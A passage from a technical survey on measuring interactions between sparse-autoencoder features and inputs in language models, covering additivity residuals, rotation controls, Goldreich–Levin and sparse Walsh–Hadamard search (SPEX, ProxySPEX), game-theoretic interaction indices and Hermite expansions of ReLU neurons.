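The mean output is 2.0. Keeping the first feature raises the output by 1.4 on average, so its coefficient is half that, 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the second feature. The pair coefficient is $(3.4 - 2.0 - 1.6 + 1.0)/4 = 0.2$. The variance is therefore $0.49 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.78$, and $\text{SAR}_1 = 0.04/0.78$, or about 5%.

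The second feature adds 1.4 when the first is present and only 0.6 when it is absent. Squaring the coefficients makes this moderate interaction look small, so the result seems nearly additive.

The last column of the table gives the predictions made by starting from the full set and adding up the effects of removing each feature alone. Their mean squared error is 0.16, four times that of the best additive fit. With 16 features the ratio can be far larger. It is 151 if all 120 pairs interact equally strongly in the same direction and there are no higher-order terms. $\text{SAR}_1$ is the error of an additive formula fitted to many subsets, so it doesn't measure how accurate our predictions would be if we removed each feature once and added up the results.

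A small residual guarantees that the approximation ranks subsets well. For two subsets drawn independently at random, the weighted error rate is the share of the average squared gap between their true responses that comes from pairs the approximation puts in the wrong order. Ma, Mei and Sala prove that this rate is at most $\text{SAR}_r$ for the best approximation of order $r$. This holds because an approximation can reverse two responses only if its errors on them differ by at least the true gap. The average squared difference between the two errors is twice the error variance, and the average squared gap is twice the variance of $g$.

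### Eighteen settings and a rotation control

The main experiments test six behaviours in one layer each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The behaviours are copying a repeated name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun in a biography, recalling a fact from the CounterFact dataset, comparing two numbers, and identifying an indirect object (IOI). In IOI, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". Ma, Mei and Sala sample 384 subsets for each prompt, fit the coefficients by least squares on 256 of them, and calculate the residual on the other 128.

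With 1,000 prompts per setting, the median first-order residual ranges from 1.5% for IOI in Mistral to 8.2% for pronouns in Llama. The median is above zero in all 57 settings tested when other layers and four smaller models are included. Any nonlinearity in the later layers would make the median positive, so its size is more informative than its sign. When the output was a linear function of the altered activation, the estimate was zero to within rounding error, as expected.

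The later layers may be so close to linear over this range that any 16 vectors would give a small residual. To test this, Ma, Mei and Sala replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them. They multiplied the matrix of contributions by a random rotation that leaves the sum of all 16 unchanged, then kept or removed subsets of the new vectors. This control is well matched because the rotated vectors span the same space and the altered activations have the same mean and covariance as before. The table gives the median first-order residual over 100 prompts, with eight rotations per prompt.

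| Behaviour | Gemma, SAE | Gemma, rotated | Mistral, SAE | Mistral, rotated | Llama, SAE | Llama, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 4.1% | 8.3% | 2.3% | 5.8% | 5.9% | 16.6% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 3.3% | 7.6% | 2.2% | 12.0% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Pronoun choice | 3.9% | 8.1% | 2.4% | 14.1% | 10.9% | 14.9% |
| Factual recall | 5.6% | 9.4% | 5.5% | 13.3% | 8.0% | 13.8% |
| IOI | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 7.9% |
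| Comparing numbers | 2.2% | 3.2% | 6.5% | 6.6% | 6.3% | 17.8% |

The SAE features have a lower residual than their random rotations in all 18 settings. The difference is largest for subject–verb agreement and pronouns in Mistral, where rotation raises the residual more than fivefold (from 0.0218 to 0.1196 for agreement). It is negligible for number comparisons in Mistral, where the SAE residual is lower than that of the median rotation on only 54% of prompts. The SAE's directions therefore contribute to the additivity. But even random mixtures leave at most 18% of the variance unexplained, so much of the additivity comes from the later layers.

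Some of the gap could also come from the uneven sizes of SAE features, which can have very different strengths, because rotation changes the lengths of the individual vectors. If one contribution is much longer than the other 15, the output depends mainly on whether that feature is present, and a function of one on/off input is always first-order, however nonlinear the model is. After rotation, many of the new vectors contain a piece of the long one, and the same nonlinearity shows up as interactions between them. A comparison with random vectors of the same lengths as the SAE contributions would help to settle this.

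Accurate reconstruction is a different property from additivity. Ma, Mei and Sala compared six SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, and measured how often the additive fit predicted the wrong direction for a change in behaviour. These mistakes were more common on prompts with a higher SAR (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.43), but were almost unrelated to reconstruction error. The correlation with SAR is partly built in, because SAR and the mistakes both depend on the same fitted predictions. Polynomial SAEs such as *PolySAE* (2026) add products of features to the decoder, so they model interactions in the reconstruction, which need not match the interactions in behaviour.

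### Adding pairs, and the error from fitting them

A first-order model of 16 features has 17 coefficients, and a pairwise model has 137. Ma, Mei and Sala compared the two models by rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual responses on the test subsets. The pairwise model had higher rank fidelity in all 18 settings, averaging 0.9959 compared with 0.9782 for the first-order model. When each model was used to choose the subset with the highest response, the first-order model's choice fell short of the best test subset by 2.7% of the range of responses, and the pairwise model's choice by 0.5%.

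Extra coefficients alone don't explain the improvement. In another control, the researchers replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 random third-order terms, and the pairwise model ranked subsets better than the resulting model in every setting. The third-order model is a fairly weak comparison, since it includes only about a fifth of the 560 third-order terms and could easily miss the largest ones.

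The estimates of how much pairwise interactions leave unexplained are too high. If the residual behaves like random noise, a model with $k$ coefficients fitted to $n$ samples has a test error of roughly $n/(n-k)$ times the true residual. With 256 fitting subsets, that factor is 1.07 for the first-order model but 2.15 for the pairwise one. When the number of fitting subsets rose from 160 to 256, the reported second-order residual fell from 3.1% to 0.9%, a factor of 3.4, which is close to the 3.2 that this rule predicts. The true average is therefore probably nearer 0.4%.

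Ma, Mei and Sala also warn against treating their second-order residual as precise. Its error makes pairs look less important than they are. For example, in Gemma's number comparisons, pairs appear to explain only 28% of what the first-order model misses, but applying the rule to both models raises this to about 65%.

So for one prompt and 16 features, 137 numbers describe the response almost completely. This doesn't extend directly to a whole dictionary, because thousands of features form millions of pairs, and we would need a way to find the few with large interactions without fitting them all.

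### Depth and the size of the change

The residual usually falls with depth. For name copying in Mistral, it is 18% at layer 8 and 2% at layer 24, and it falls between the earliest and latest layers in eight of nine comparisons. Later features may combine more simply, but there is also less computation left after a later layer, so features have fewer chances to interact. The residual for rotated vectors also falls in eight of nine comparisons, so at least part of the trend doesn't depend on the SAE. The SAE features still have lower residuals than the rotations in all 33 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. For name copying in Llama, however, the residual drops from 20% at layer 8 to 4% at layer 21 and then rises to 26% at layer 27. The shorter remaining computation can't explain that rise.

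The residual also depends on how much of each feature the experimenter removes. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) proves that if the output is a smooth function of an activation, the interaction between two changes to that activation is at most the product of their sizes times the output's maximum curvature. Halving two small changes thus divides their interaction by about four but their separate effects by only two. Since SAR compares squares, it should fall to about a quarter. When Ma, Mei and Sala removed only half of each contribution, $\text{SAR}_1$ fell in eight of nine settings. Any smooth model looks additive if the changes are small enough, so a residual is hard to interpret without knowing how far the experiment moved the activations.

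### Steering with 16 features

Researchers also steer models by adding SAE directions to their activations to change their behaviour. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) selects the feature in each layer whose strength correlates best with correct answers, and adds its direction while the model generates text. It scales each direction by the feature's average strength on questions that the model answers correctly.

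Ma, Mei and Sala took 16 of these features from layers 12 to 30 of Llama-3.1 8B. Cho and colleagues had selected them for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. Ma, Mei and Sala measured accuracy on 1,400 questions for each of 1,024 random combinations, and used half of the combinations to fit the models. The first-order model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and the pairwise model left 39%, or a little under 30% after correcting for fitting error as above. Adding pairs raised the rank fidelity from 0.59 to 0.78, which is well below that of even the first-order models in the removal experiments.

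One likely reason is that a direction added at an early layer changes what all the later layers compute, including their response to the other directions. Using accuracy as the output also matters, because a question counts as correct only if the right option has the highest logit. Accuracy is therefore an average of on/off functions, and a tiny change in a logit can flip the result for a question that is close to a tie.

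These flips could easily matter because the steering effects are small. Cho and colleagues report that all 31 features together raised accuracy from 32.13% to 34.71%, and that only five improved it on their own in validation. If the 16 features shared a gain of this size equally and their effects added up, accuracy would vary between subsets with a standard deviation of 0.32 percentage points. If 100 of the 1,400 questions were close to ties and flipped unpredictably, they would add a standard deviation of 0.36 points and account for more than half of the total variance. The flips are repeatable, but in a Fourier expansion they look like noise spread over many high-order terms. They can't explain the whole residual, because pairs recover at least a quarter of the variance. Recording the average logit of the correct answer instead of the accuracy would show how much of the rest comes from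 ties.

The 64% figure is also uncertain. In a run with only 384 combinations, the first-order residual for the same 16 features was 78%. Results for the 14 subject areas, with 100 questions each, range from 22% for engineering to 92% for chemistry. In law, adding pairwise terms raised the residual from 77% to 93%. The best pairwise approximation cannot be worse than the best additive one, so this increase must come from estimation error.

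### How far the small residuals reach

All these experiments measure a behaviour as the output, not a later feature. A logit difference combines the effects of many later features, so their interactions can cancel, and an interaction that hardly affects the two logits hardly affects the residual. So we can't conclude from a residual of 2% that each later feature is a nearly linear function of the earlier ones.

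*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes tests on later SAE features in a model trained on single-cell data instead of text. For 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway, removing both always had a smaller effect than the sum of the separate removals, with a median ratio of 0.74. Features from the same pathway were likely to overlap, whereas Ma, Mei and Sala chose features only by strength.

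Work on attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer, suggests that this choice matters a lot. GPT-2 small has heads that supply the answer in the IOI task and backup heads that take over when those are removed. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing all eleven of these heads together lowers the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their individual effects, 0.67. The effects of removing a random set of eleven heads are roughly additive.

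Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an interaction that reverses an effect. They replaced the outputs of all the heads outside the 26-head IOI circuit with outputs from a different prompt. This lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when they had replaced the circuit's outputs too. By contrast, Kadu and colleagues examined one connection inside the circuit and found that changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A single task in a single model can thus contain both near-additive and strongly interacting parts, and measuring only the 16 strongest features at one layer may miss the strong interactions. The residual also depends somewhat on the number of features. For number comparisons in Gemma-3 1B, it rose from 4.6% with 6 features to 8.7% with 20.

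Removing half of the strongest features may also produce activations that no real text would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions, including replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, move activations away from their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. An interaction in such a pathway would raise SAR even though it plays no part in the model's normal computation.

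Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways of this kind in four language models and showed that an activation's distance from natural ones poorly predicts whether an intervention relies on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range, but about 30% did for one type of optimised intervention on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. These interventions were meant to change the model's answer, so the rates for removing SAE features could be quite different. Ma, Mei and Sala tried a milder version of removal, keeping each feature with probability 0.75, and pairs still improved the ranking in all nine settings they tested.

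Finally, each prompt has its own coefficients, and the experiment varies only features that are active on that prompt. Suppose a feature raises the output by 1 when the prompt is a question and lowers it by 1 when the prompt is a statement. No single weight describes the feature on both kinds of prompt, but its effect on any one prompt is a single number, so every prompt could still have a residual of zero. The experiment would detect this interaction only if a feature that represents "question" or "statement" were among the 16.

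## Finding the few large interaction terms

Ma, Mei and Sala could fit a pairwise model with 137 coefficients because they had already narrowed each prompt down to 16 features. With 1,000 features there would be 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and $2^{1000}$ terms in all. That is too many to fit, but if only a few are large, some methods can find them without measuring the rest.

A function with few large terms is sparse, which is different from being low-order. The parity of 100 inputs has only one term, but that term has order 100. The sum of the products of all pairs of 1,000 inputs has order 2 but 499,500 equally large terms. Least-squares fits of all pairs rely on the function being low-order, whereas the algorithms below rely mainly on it being sparse.

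Parseval's identity limits how many large terms there can be. If the mean square of $f$ is 1, at most $1/\theta^2$ coefficients have size $\theta$ or more, so no more than 100 can reach 0.1, however many inputs there are. The hard part is knowing which coefficients to measure, since measuring any one of them is easy. We average $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ over random inputs, and the number of runs needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, whatever the order of the term. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) states this bound.

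### The Goldreich–Levin search

Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published their algorithm in 1989 for use in cryptography. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* explains that if a parity agrees with a two-valued function on at least a fraction $1/2 + \varepsilon$ of inputs, its coefficient is at least $2\varepsilon$, so searching for such parities means searching for large coefficients. Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour used the same idea in 1991 to learn decision trees.

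The search begins by dividing the terms into those that contain input 1 and those that don't. It estimates the weight of each group, meaning the sum of its squared coefficients, and discards any group with a weight below $\theta^2$, since such a group can't contain a coefficient of size $\theta$. It then splits each remaining group according to whether the terms contain input 2, and so on. After $n$ rounds, every remaining group consists of a single term. The groups in a round don't overlap, so at most $1/\theta^2$ of them can have enough weight to keep.

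To estimate a weight without listing the terms, write $u$ for the inputs that the search has already considered and $v$ for the others. Let $A$ be the inputs among $u$ that every term in the group contains. For a fixed $v$, averaging $f(u,v)\chi_A(u)$ over $u$ removes all the terms outside the group. By Parseval's identity, the mean square of what remains is the group's weight. The square of an average equals the average product of two independent copies, so

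$$W = \mathbb{E}_{u,u',v}\big[f(u,v)\,\chi_A(u)\,f(u',v)\,\chi_A(u')\big].$$

Each sample takes two runs with the same $v$ but different values of $u$, so we must be able to choose the inputs rather than rely on a fixed dataset.

Suppose eight inputs are coded as $\pm1$ and the output is $x_3x_6$, so 255 of the 256 coefficients are zero. In the first round, the terms with input 1 have total weight 0 and those without it have total weight 1. In the third round, all the weight is in the group with input 3, and in the sixth, it is in the group with input 6. After eight rounds and 16 weights, only $\{3,6\}$ is left.

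With 100 pairs of runs per weight, which gives a standard error of at most 0.1, the search takes 3,200 runs for eight inputs. It is easier to run all 256 settings and compute every coefficient with the fast Hadamard transform, which takes about $N\log N$ steps for $N$ settings (*Nearly Optimal Deterministic Algorithm for Sparse Walsh-Hadamard Transform* (2015)). But to find one interacting pair among 1,000 inputs, the search would take 400,000 runs, while running every setting would take about $10^{301}$.

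Real functions also have many small coefficients, and a guarantee that covers them requires many runs. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, extend the search to biased inputs and to inputs with more than two values. The basis function of a rare input is large whenever that input is on, so a few samples can distort an average. They therefore average the samples in separate blocks and take the median of those averages. For 1,000 on/off inputs, $\theta = 0.1$ and 99% confidence, their formulas require about 195 million runs to estimate a single weight. This is a worst-case figure, and versions that need fewer runs have weaker guarantees. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) describes one whose number of runs grows only as $n/\theta^2$, but which has just an even chance of finding a large coefficient.

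Koriche and Bounia use the search to find a small set of inputs that largely determines a classifier's output. On neural networks, the search found the best set more often than a greedy method, which adds the most helpful input at each step, and the advantage grew with the size of the set. A greedy method can miss inputs 3 and 6 in the example above because neither helps without the other.

### Activation Spectroscopy

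Most combinations of on and off neurons inside a network never occur. In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) adapt the Goldreich–Levin search to this situation. They record which neurons in a layer are on for each example, and treat an output logit as a function of that pattern. They set the function to zero for patterns that never occur in the data, so only observed patterns affect the coefficients.

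Correlated neurons produce redundant terms. In an example from the paper, five neurons show only four patterns. Neurons 1 and 2 take all four combinations of values, neurons 3 and 4 and the output always equal $x_1x_2$, and neuron 5 is always on. Eight products are identical on these patterns, including $x_3$, $x_1x_2$ and the product of all five neurons, so each has a coefficient of 1/8. A list of large terms would include the five-way interaction, even though neuron 3 alone predicts the output. To avoid this, the method adds a neuron to a subset only if it doesn't correlate strongly with any product of neurons already there. This shortens the list, but it's impossible to tell from the data which of the equivalent terms the network uses.

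Reing and colleagues argue that the original search's sampling guarantees still apply. But the formula for $W$ needs pairs of patterns that agree on every neuron in $v$, and two patterns recorded from a large layer will rarely do so. This makes the weights much harder to estimate than for a function we can run on any input.

In a test with four relevant inputs and 96 random ones, the method came closer to the true influences than the standard attribution methods did. With 1,000 samples per estimate, its total variation distance from the true influences was 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the next best method. With 50 samples, the distances were 0.19 and 0.25, and the method reliably found only the largest coefficients.

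Reing and colleagues also applied it to an intermediate layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits. Training with more dropout, which switches off random neurons, led to smaller subsets and more redundancy. In layer 10 of RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to classify emotions, the search returned subsets of up to four neurons. Disrupting these subsets changed the classification of 32.4% of 6,400 sentences. This figure is hard to judge without a comparison with randomly chosen neurons. Changing individual neurons and changing the whole group led to different results in only 0.96% of cases. For one sentence, changing neuron 700 altered the predicted sentiment, but changing neurons 436, 700 and 744 together did not. Such interactions therefore exist in RoBERTa, but they seldom affected the final decision.

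Reing and colleagues warn that reducing activations to on or off may lose a lot of information. In every experiment, each on/off pattern matched only one activation vector, but they don't know how general this is. It is also weak evidence that little information is lost in a layer with hundreds of neurons, which has so many possible patterns that two examples would rarely share one anyway.

### Sparse Walsh–Hadamard recovery

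The Walsh–Hadamard transform computes a function's Fourier coefficients from its outputs. Sparse versions evaluate the function at only a small, structured selection of settings, which leaves large groups of terms indistinguishable, and then identify the term in each group responsible for the result.

Take $x_3x_6$ again, and choose two sets of inputs, $A = \{1,2,3,4\}$ and $B = \{1,3,5,7\}$. Starting with all eight inputs at $+1$, run the function four times: with nothing flipped, with $A$ flipped, with $B$ flipped, and with the inputs in exactly one of the sets flipped. The outputs are $1, -1, -1, 1$. These runs distinguish terms only by whether they share an odd or even number of inputs with $A$, and likewise with $B$. The 256 terms thus fall into four groups of 64, and a four-point transform gives the sum of the coefficients in each group. The pair $\{3,6\}$ shares one input with each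 set, so it belongs to the odd–odd group. That group's sum is

$$\tfrac14\big(1 - (-1) - (-1) + 1\big) = 1,$$

and the other three sums are zero.

We identify the term by repeating the four runs once for each input, with that input flipped in all four. Flipping an input reverses the sign of every term that contains it. The odd–odd sum changes to $-1$ when input 3 or input 6 is flipped and stays at $1$ for the others, so the term is $\{3,6\}$. This takes 36 runs in total.

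Now suppose the output is $x_3x_6 + x_1$. Input 1 is in both sets, so the two terms collide in the odd–odd group. The group's sum is 2 at first and drops to 0 when input 1, 3 or 6 is flipped. A single term would change only its sign, so the group must contain more than one. Using the sets $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ instead would put the two terms in different groups. Once we have identified a term in one grouping, we can subtract it from every other grouping, which often leaves another term alone in its group.

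For large $n$, flipping each input separately takes too many runs. If no important term has more than $t$ inputs, about $t\log_2 n$ repetitions are enough when each one flips a set of inputs chosen using an error-correcting code. With 973 inputs and $t=5$, this means 50 repetitions instead of 973.

*SPRIGHT* (2015) describes a version of this method that tolerates noise. Its guarantee assumes that the non-zero terms are spread uniformly at random over all $2^n$ possible terms. With 1,000 inputs, a random term would contain about 500 of them, far more than researchers expect interactions in language models to involve.

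### SPEX: interactions between hundreds of words

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) apply sparse recovery to the inputs of language models. They report that the 2014 version of SPRIGHT failed on all their problems, so they added the error-correcting code and a more robust decoder. They leave a theoretical analysis for later, so the evidence for their version is experimental.

The inputs are the words or sentences of one text, each of which the experimenter keeps or replaces with a placeholder. The output is a single number, such as the logit for a positive review. For questions with a written answer, it is a measure of the probability the model assigns to its original answer. SPEX uses three random groupings with 256 groups each and assumes that most important terms have at most five inputs. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, from 21,504 runs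 for 12 to 36 inputs to 43,008 for 974 to 1,992. With 1,000 inputs, there are more than eight trillion possible five-input terms.

The table gives the average $R^2$ on 10,000 random masks per text. The second-order column uses a least-squares fit of all pairs, which was practical only for shorter texts. Sentiment consists mostly of film reviews, and HotpotQA and DROP are question-answering datasets.

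| Dataset and number of inputs | Best first-order method | All pairs | SPEX | Terms SPEX found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 150 |
| Sentiment, 128–255 words | 0.63 | – | 0.82 | 114 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 77 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | 0.55 | 36 |
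| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 79 |

SPEX explained more variance than the first-order methods in every row. It also needed far fewer terms than there are pairs of inputs, except on the shortest texts, which had 8 to 15 inputs. On the longest reviews, it found fewer terms than there were words. However, the number of groups was the same for all lengths, so many small terms may have been lost in the noise, and 29% of the variance remained unexplained. The low count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats long reviews more simply.

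The first-order figures are much lower than the 92% to 98% that Ma, Mei and Sala found in their main removal experiments. On HotpotQA, the summed effects of individual sentences explained only 38% of the variance for the shortest inputs. This makes sense because the questions require facts from several sentences, so removing one sentence may make another useless. The experiments also differ in that SPEX measures the whole network instead of the layers after some activation, and masking half of a text changes the input far more than removing half of 16 features at one token.

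Some of the recovered terms are easy to interpret. In "Her acting never fails to impress", first-order methods give positive scores to "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX attributes the effect to the pair. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, SPEX's largest third-order term consisted of the three sentences that human annotators marked as necessary for the answer.

### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy of terms

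Tens of thousands of runs per text are too many for a large model. The large high-order terms that SPEX finds tend to come with large terms on subsets of the same inputs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use this pattern to reduce the number of runs about tenfold. For each of the $k$ largest terms, they removed one input at a time and checked whether the term on the remaining inputs was also among the $k$ largest. On 20 texts from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, this was true more than 80% of the time.

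Part of this figure is automatic, because removing the only input from a first-order term leaves the constant. Every first-order term therefore scores 100% if the constant is among the $k$ largest terms. Butler and colleagues also tried a stricter measure, which requires all subsets of a term to be among the $k$ largest. The score on this measure fell somewhat as $k$ grew but still indicated a strong hierarchy. A strong hierarchy doesn't imply that the model has separate low-order effects, though, because a single AND has Fourier coefficients of equal size on every subset of its inputs.

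Statisticians have long used a similar assumption, called heredity, when choosing which interactions to include in a model. For example, *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022) considers a larger set of inputs only if enough of its subsets already show strong effects.

ProxySPEX runs the language model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the results. These are small decision trees added one at a time, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. A tree's Fourier expansion is easy to calculate exactly. At a split on input $i$, with expansions $L$ and $R$ for the two branches, the average $(L+R)/2$ gives the terms without $i$, and half the difference gives the terms with $i$. About 200 of the resulting terms are enough to match the accuracy of the full expansion. For $n$ inputs, Butler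 and colleagues used up to $8n\log_2 n$ runs, or about 5,300 for 100 inputs. The explanations were roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than first-order ones.

Trees choose their splits greedily, so they work best when inputs also have individual effects. Butler and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that trees do badly on a function with only ten random fifth-order terms. The hidden pair $x_3x_6$ causes the same problem because splitting on either input alone doesn't improve the prediction. SPEX would find that pair easily.

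Butler and colleagues also applied the method to model components. For each group of three layers they tested in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they switched off 5,000 random subsets of the 96 attention heads and measured accuracy on 120 history questions. Removing the heads chosen by ProxySPEX reduced accuracy on new questions less than removing those chosen by a first-order method. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the variance in later layers. Some of these interactions come from the experiment itself. To compensate for missing heads, they scaled up the remaining ones in the same layer, so each head's contribution depended on how many others were present. But they did this in every layer, so the scaling doesn't by itself explain the increase with depth.

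### Fourier, Möbius and Shapley-type terms

Whether a function is sparse depends on the basis. With inputs $y_i$ coded as 0 or 1, any function can also be written as an ordinary polynomial,

$$f(y) = \sum_T m(T)\prod_{i\in T} y_i.$$

The numbers $m(T)$ are its Möbius coefficients, which game theorists call Harsanyi dividends. Each product is the AND of the inputs in $T$. Substituting $x_i = 2y_i - 1$ into the Fourier expansion gives the conversion

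$$m(T) = 2^{|T|}\sum_{S\supseteq T}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\hat f(S).$$

We can use ORs as the building blocks instead, and Butler and colleagues derive the corresponding formula. The table gives the number of non-zero terms, including the constant, for four functions of ten inputs.

| Function of ten inputs | Fourier terms | Möbius (AND) terms | OR terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| AND | 1,024 | 1 | 1,023 |
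| OR | 1,024 | 1,023 | 1 |
| Parity | 2 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

No basis gives a short expansion for all four. Truncating the Fourier expansion of the ten-input AND doesn't help much either, since its 1,023 non-constant coefficients have equal magnitude and capturing 90% of the variance takes 921 of them. The lecture notes *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees* prove that if the absolute values of a function's coefficients add up to $L$, then $L^2/\varepsilon$ terms are enough for a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$. This bound isn't useful for AND, where $L = 1$. The function's mean square is below 0.001, so the constant 0 already achieves an error of 0.001, and for any smaller error the bound exceeds 1,000 of the 1,024 terms.

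A model's answer may depend on ten words in a text all being present. The original text contains all ten, but only one in 1,024 random masks keeps them all, so SPEX would probably miss this dependence when explaining that text. It could still have a high $R^2$.

Kang and colleagues nevertheless search in the Fourier basis and convert the result afterwards, because Möbius coefficients amplify noise. A Möbius coefficient of order $k$ is a signed sum of $2^k$ outputs, so independent errors in the outputs grow by a factor of $2^{k/2}$, or 32 at order ten. A Fourier coefficient averages over all the outputs, which reduces the errors. They say an earlier algorithm that searched for Möbius terms directly failed in practice because of the amplified noise.

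The common interaction indices from game theory are also sums of Fourier coefficients. The Banzhaf interaction index of a set $S$ is $2^{|S|}\hat f(S)$, which for a pair is the second difference averaged over all settings of the other inputs. The Shapley interaction index averages the same differences, but gives equal weight to each possible number of other inputs that are on. The Shapley value of a single input is

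$$\phi_i = 2\sum_{\substack{S\ni i\\ |S|\text{ odd}}}\frac{\hat f(S)}{|S|}.$$

This formula has no even-order terms, such as pairs, so both inputs of an XOR have a Shapley value of zero. The next table compares the indices on AND and OR.

| Index, for ten inputs | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each input | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Möbius coefficient of each pair | 0 | −1 |
| Banzhaf interaction of each pair | 0.004 | −0.004 |
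| Shapley interaction of each pair | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| Shapley–Taylor index of each pair (up to order 2) | 0.02 | −0.2 |

Unlike Shapley values, the pair indices distinguish the two gates. They are positive when inputs have an effect only together and negative when one can replace another. But their sizes differ by a factor of up to 28 for the same AND, so an interaction that Singhvi and colleagues measured with a Shapley–Taylor index can't be compared in size with a Fourier coefficient from SPEX. The Faith-Banzhaf index is closest to the measures used so far. Up to order 2, its values are the Möbius coefficients of the best pairwise approximation, so it describes the same function as Ma, Mei and Sala's pairwise model.

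### Applying the search to SAE features

The 2026 work on SAE features described so far uses other methods. Ma, Mei and Sala fit a term for every pair of features in a small set. *PolySAE* learns products of features as part of the dictionary, so that "coffee" and "star" together can produce a direction for "Starbucks" that neither produces alone. A sparse search would need only a list of features to keep or remove, as in the removal experiments.

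Sparse methods would not always be worth using. For 100 active features, a pairwise model has 5,051 coefficients, so an ordinary least-squares fit needs somewhat more than 5,051 runs. SPEX would need 31,488, and ProxySPEX about 5,300. The advantage of the sparse methods appears at order three, where there are another 161,700 terms to fit but they need no extra runs. For logit differences, pairs already explain nearly everything, so a search for higher-order terms would find little. The steering experiment is a better candidate, because a pairwise model of its 16 features left well over a quarter of the variance unexplained. ProxySPEX would need $8n\log_2 n$ runs, or 512 combinations of those features, and Ma, Mei and Sala have already measured 1,024.

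## Replacing a layer or a decoder with a polynomial

A sparse search runs the network on chosen inputs and estimates interaction terms from the outputs. We can also make those terms explicit parameters and read them directly. Researchers have done this by converting trained layers into polynomials, training networks with polynomial layers, and adding products of features to the decoder of a sparse autoencoder.

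### The Hermite expansion of a ReLU

The inputs to a layer are real numbers, not on/off values. If we assume that they follow a normal distribution, the Hermite expansion takes the place of the Fourier expansion. It writes a function of a standard normal variable $z$ as a weighted sum of the polynomials

$$\mathrm{He}_0 = 1,\quad \mathrm{He}_1 = z,\quad \mathrm{He}_2 = z^2 - 1,\quad \mathrm{He}_3 = z^3 - 3z,\ \dots$$

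The product of any two different polynomials in this list averages to zero, and the square of $\mathrm{He}_k$ averages to $k!$. So if $a_k$ is the average of $f(z)\,\mathrm{He}_k(z)$, the variance of $f$ again splits by order:

$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \sum_{k\ge1}\frac{a_k^2}{k!}.$$

Take a ReLU neuron with output $f(z) = \max(0, z+b)$, where $z$ is its weighted sum, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $b$ is its bias. Stein's lemma states that $\mathbb{E}[z\,g(z)] = \mathbb{E}[g'(z)]$ for a standard normal $z$. The neuron's slope is 1 when $z > -b$ and 0 otherwise, so

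$$a_1 = \mathbb{E}[z f(z)] = \mathbb{E}[f'(z)] = \Phi(b),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Applying the lemma to $z f(z)$ gives $\mathbb{E}[z^2 f] = \mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[z f']$, and therefore

$$a_2 = \mathbb{E}[(z^2-1)f(z)] = \mathbb{E}[z f'(z)] = \int_{-b}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,dz = \varphi(b),$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The linear coefficient is thus the probability that the neuron is on, and the quadratic coefficient is the density of inputs at its cutoff. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists the coefficients of every order, for inputs with any mean and variance.

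| Bias, in standard deviations | How often the neuron is on | Linear share of variance | Quadratic share | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 84% | 94% | 4% | 98% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23% | 97% |
| −1 | 16% | 37% | 43% | 80% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 9% | 26% | 35% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.9% | 4.8% | 5.7% |

A quadratic approximates a neuron well if the neuron is active at least half the time, but it misses most of the variance of a neuron that rarely fires. The ten-input threshold neuron behaved similarly as its cutoff rose. *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) shows more generally that a neuron correlates less with low-degree Hermite polynomials as its bias falls.

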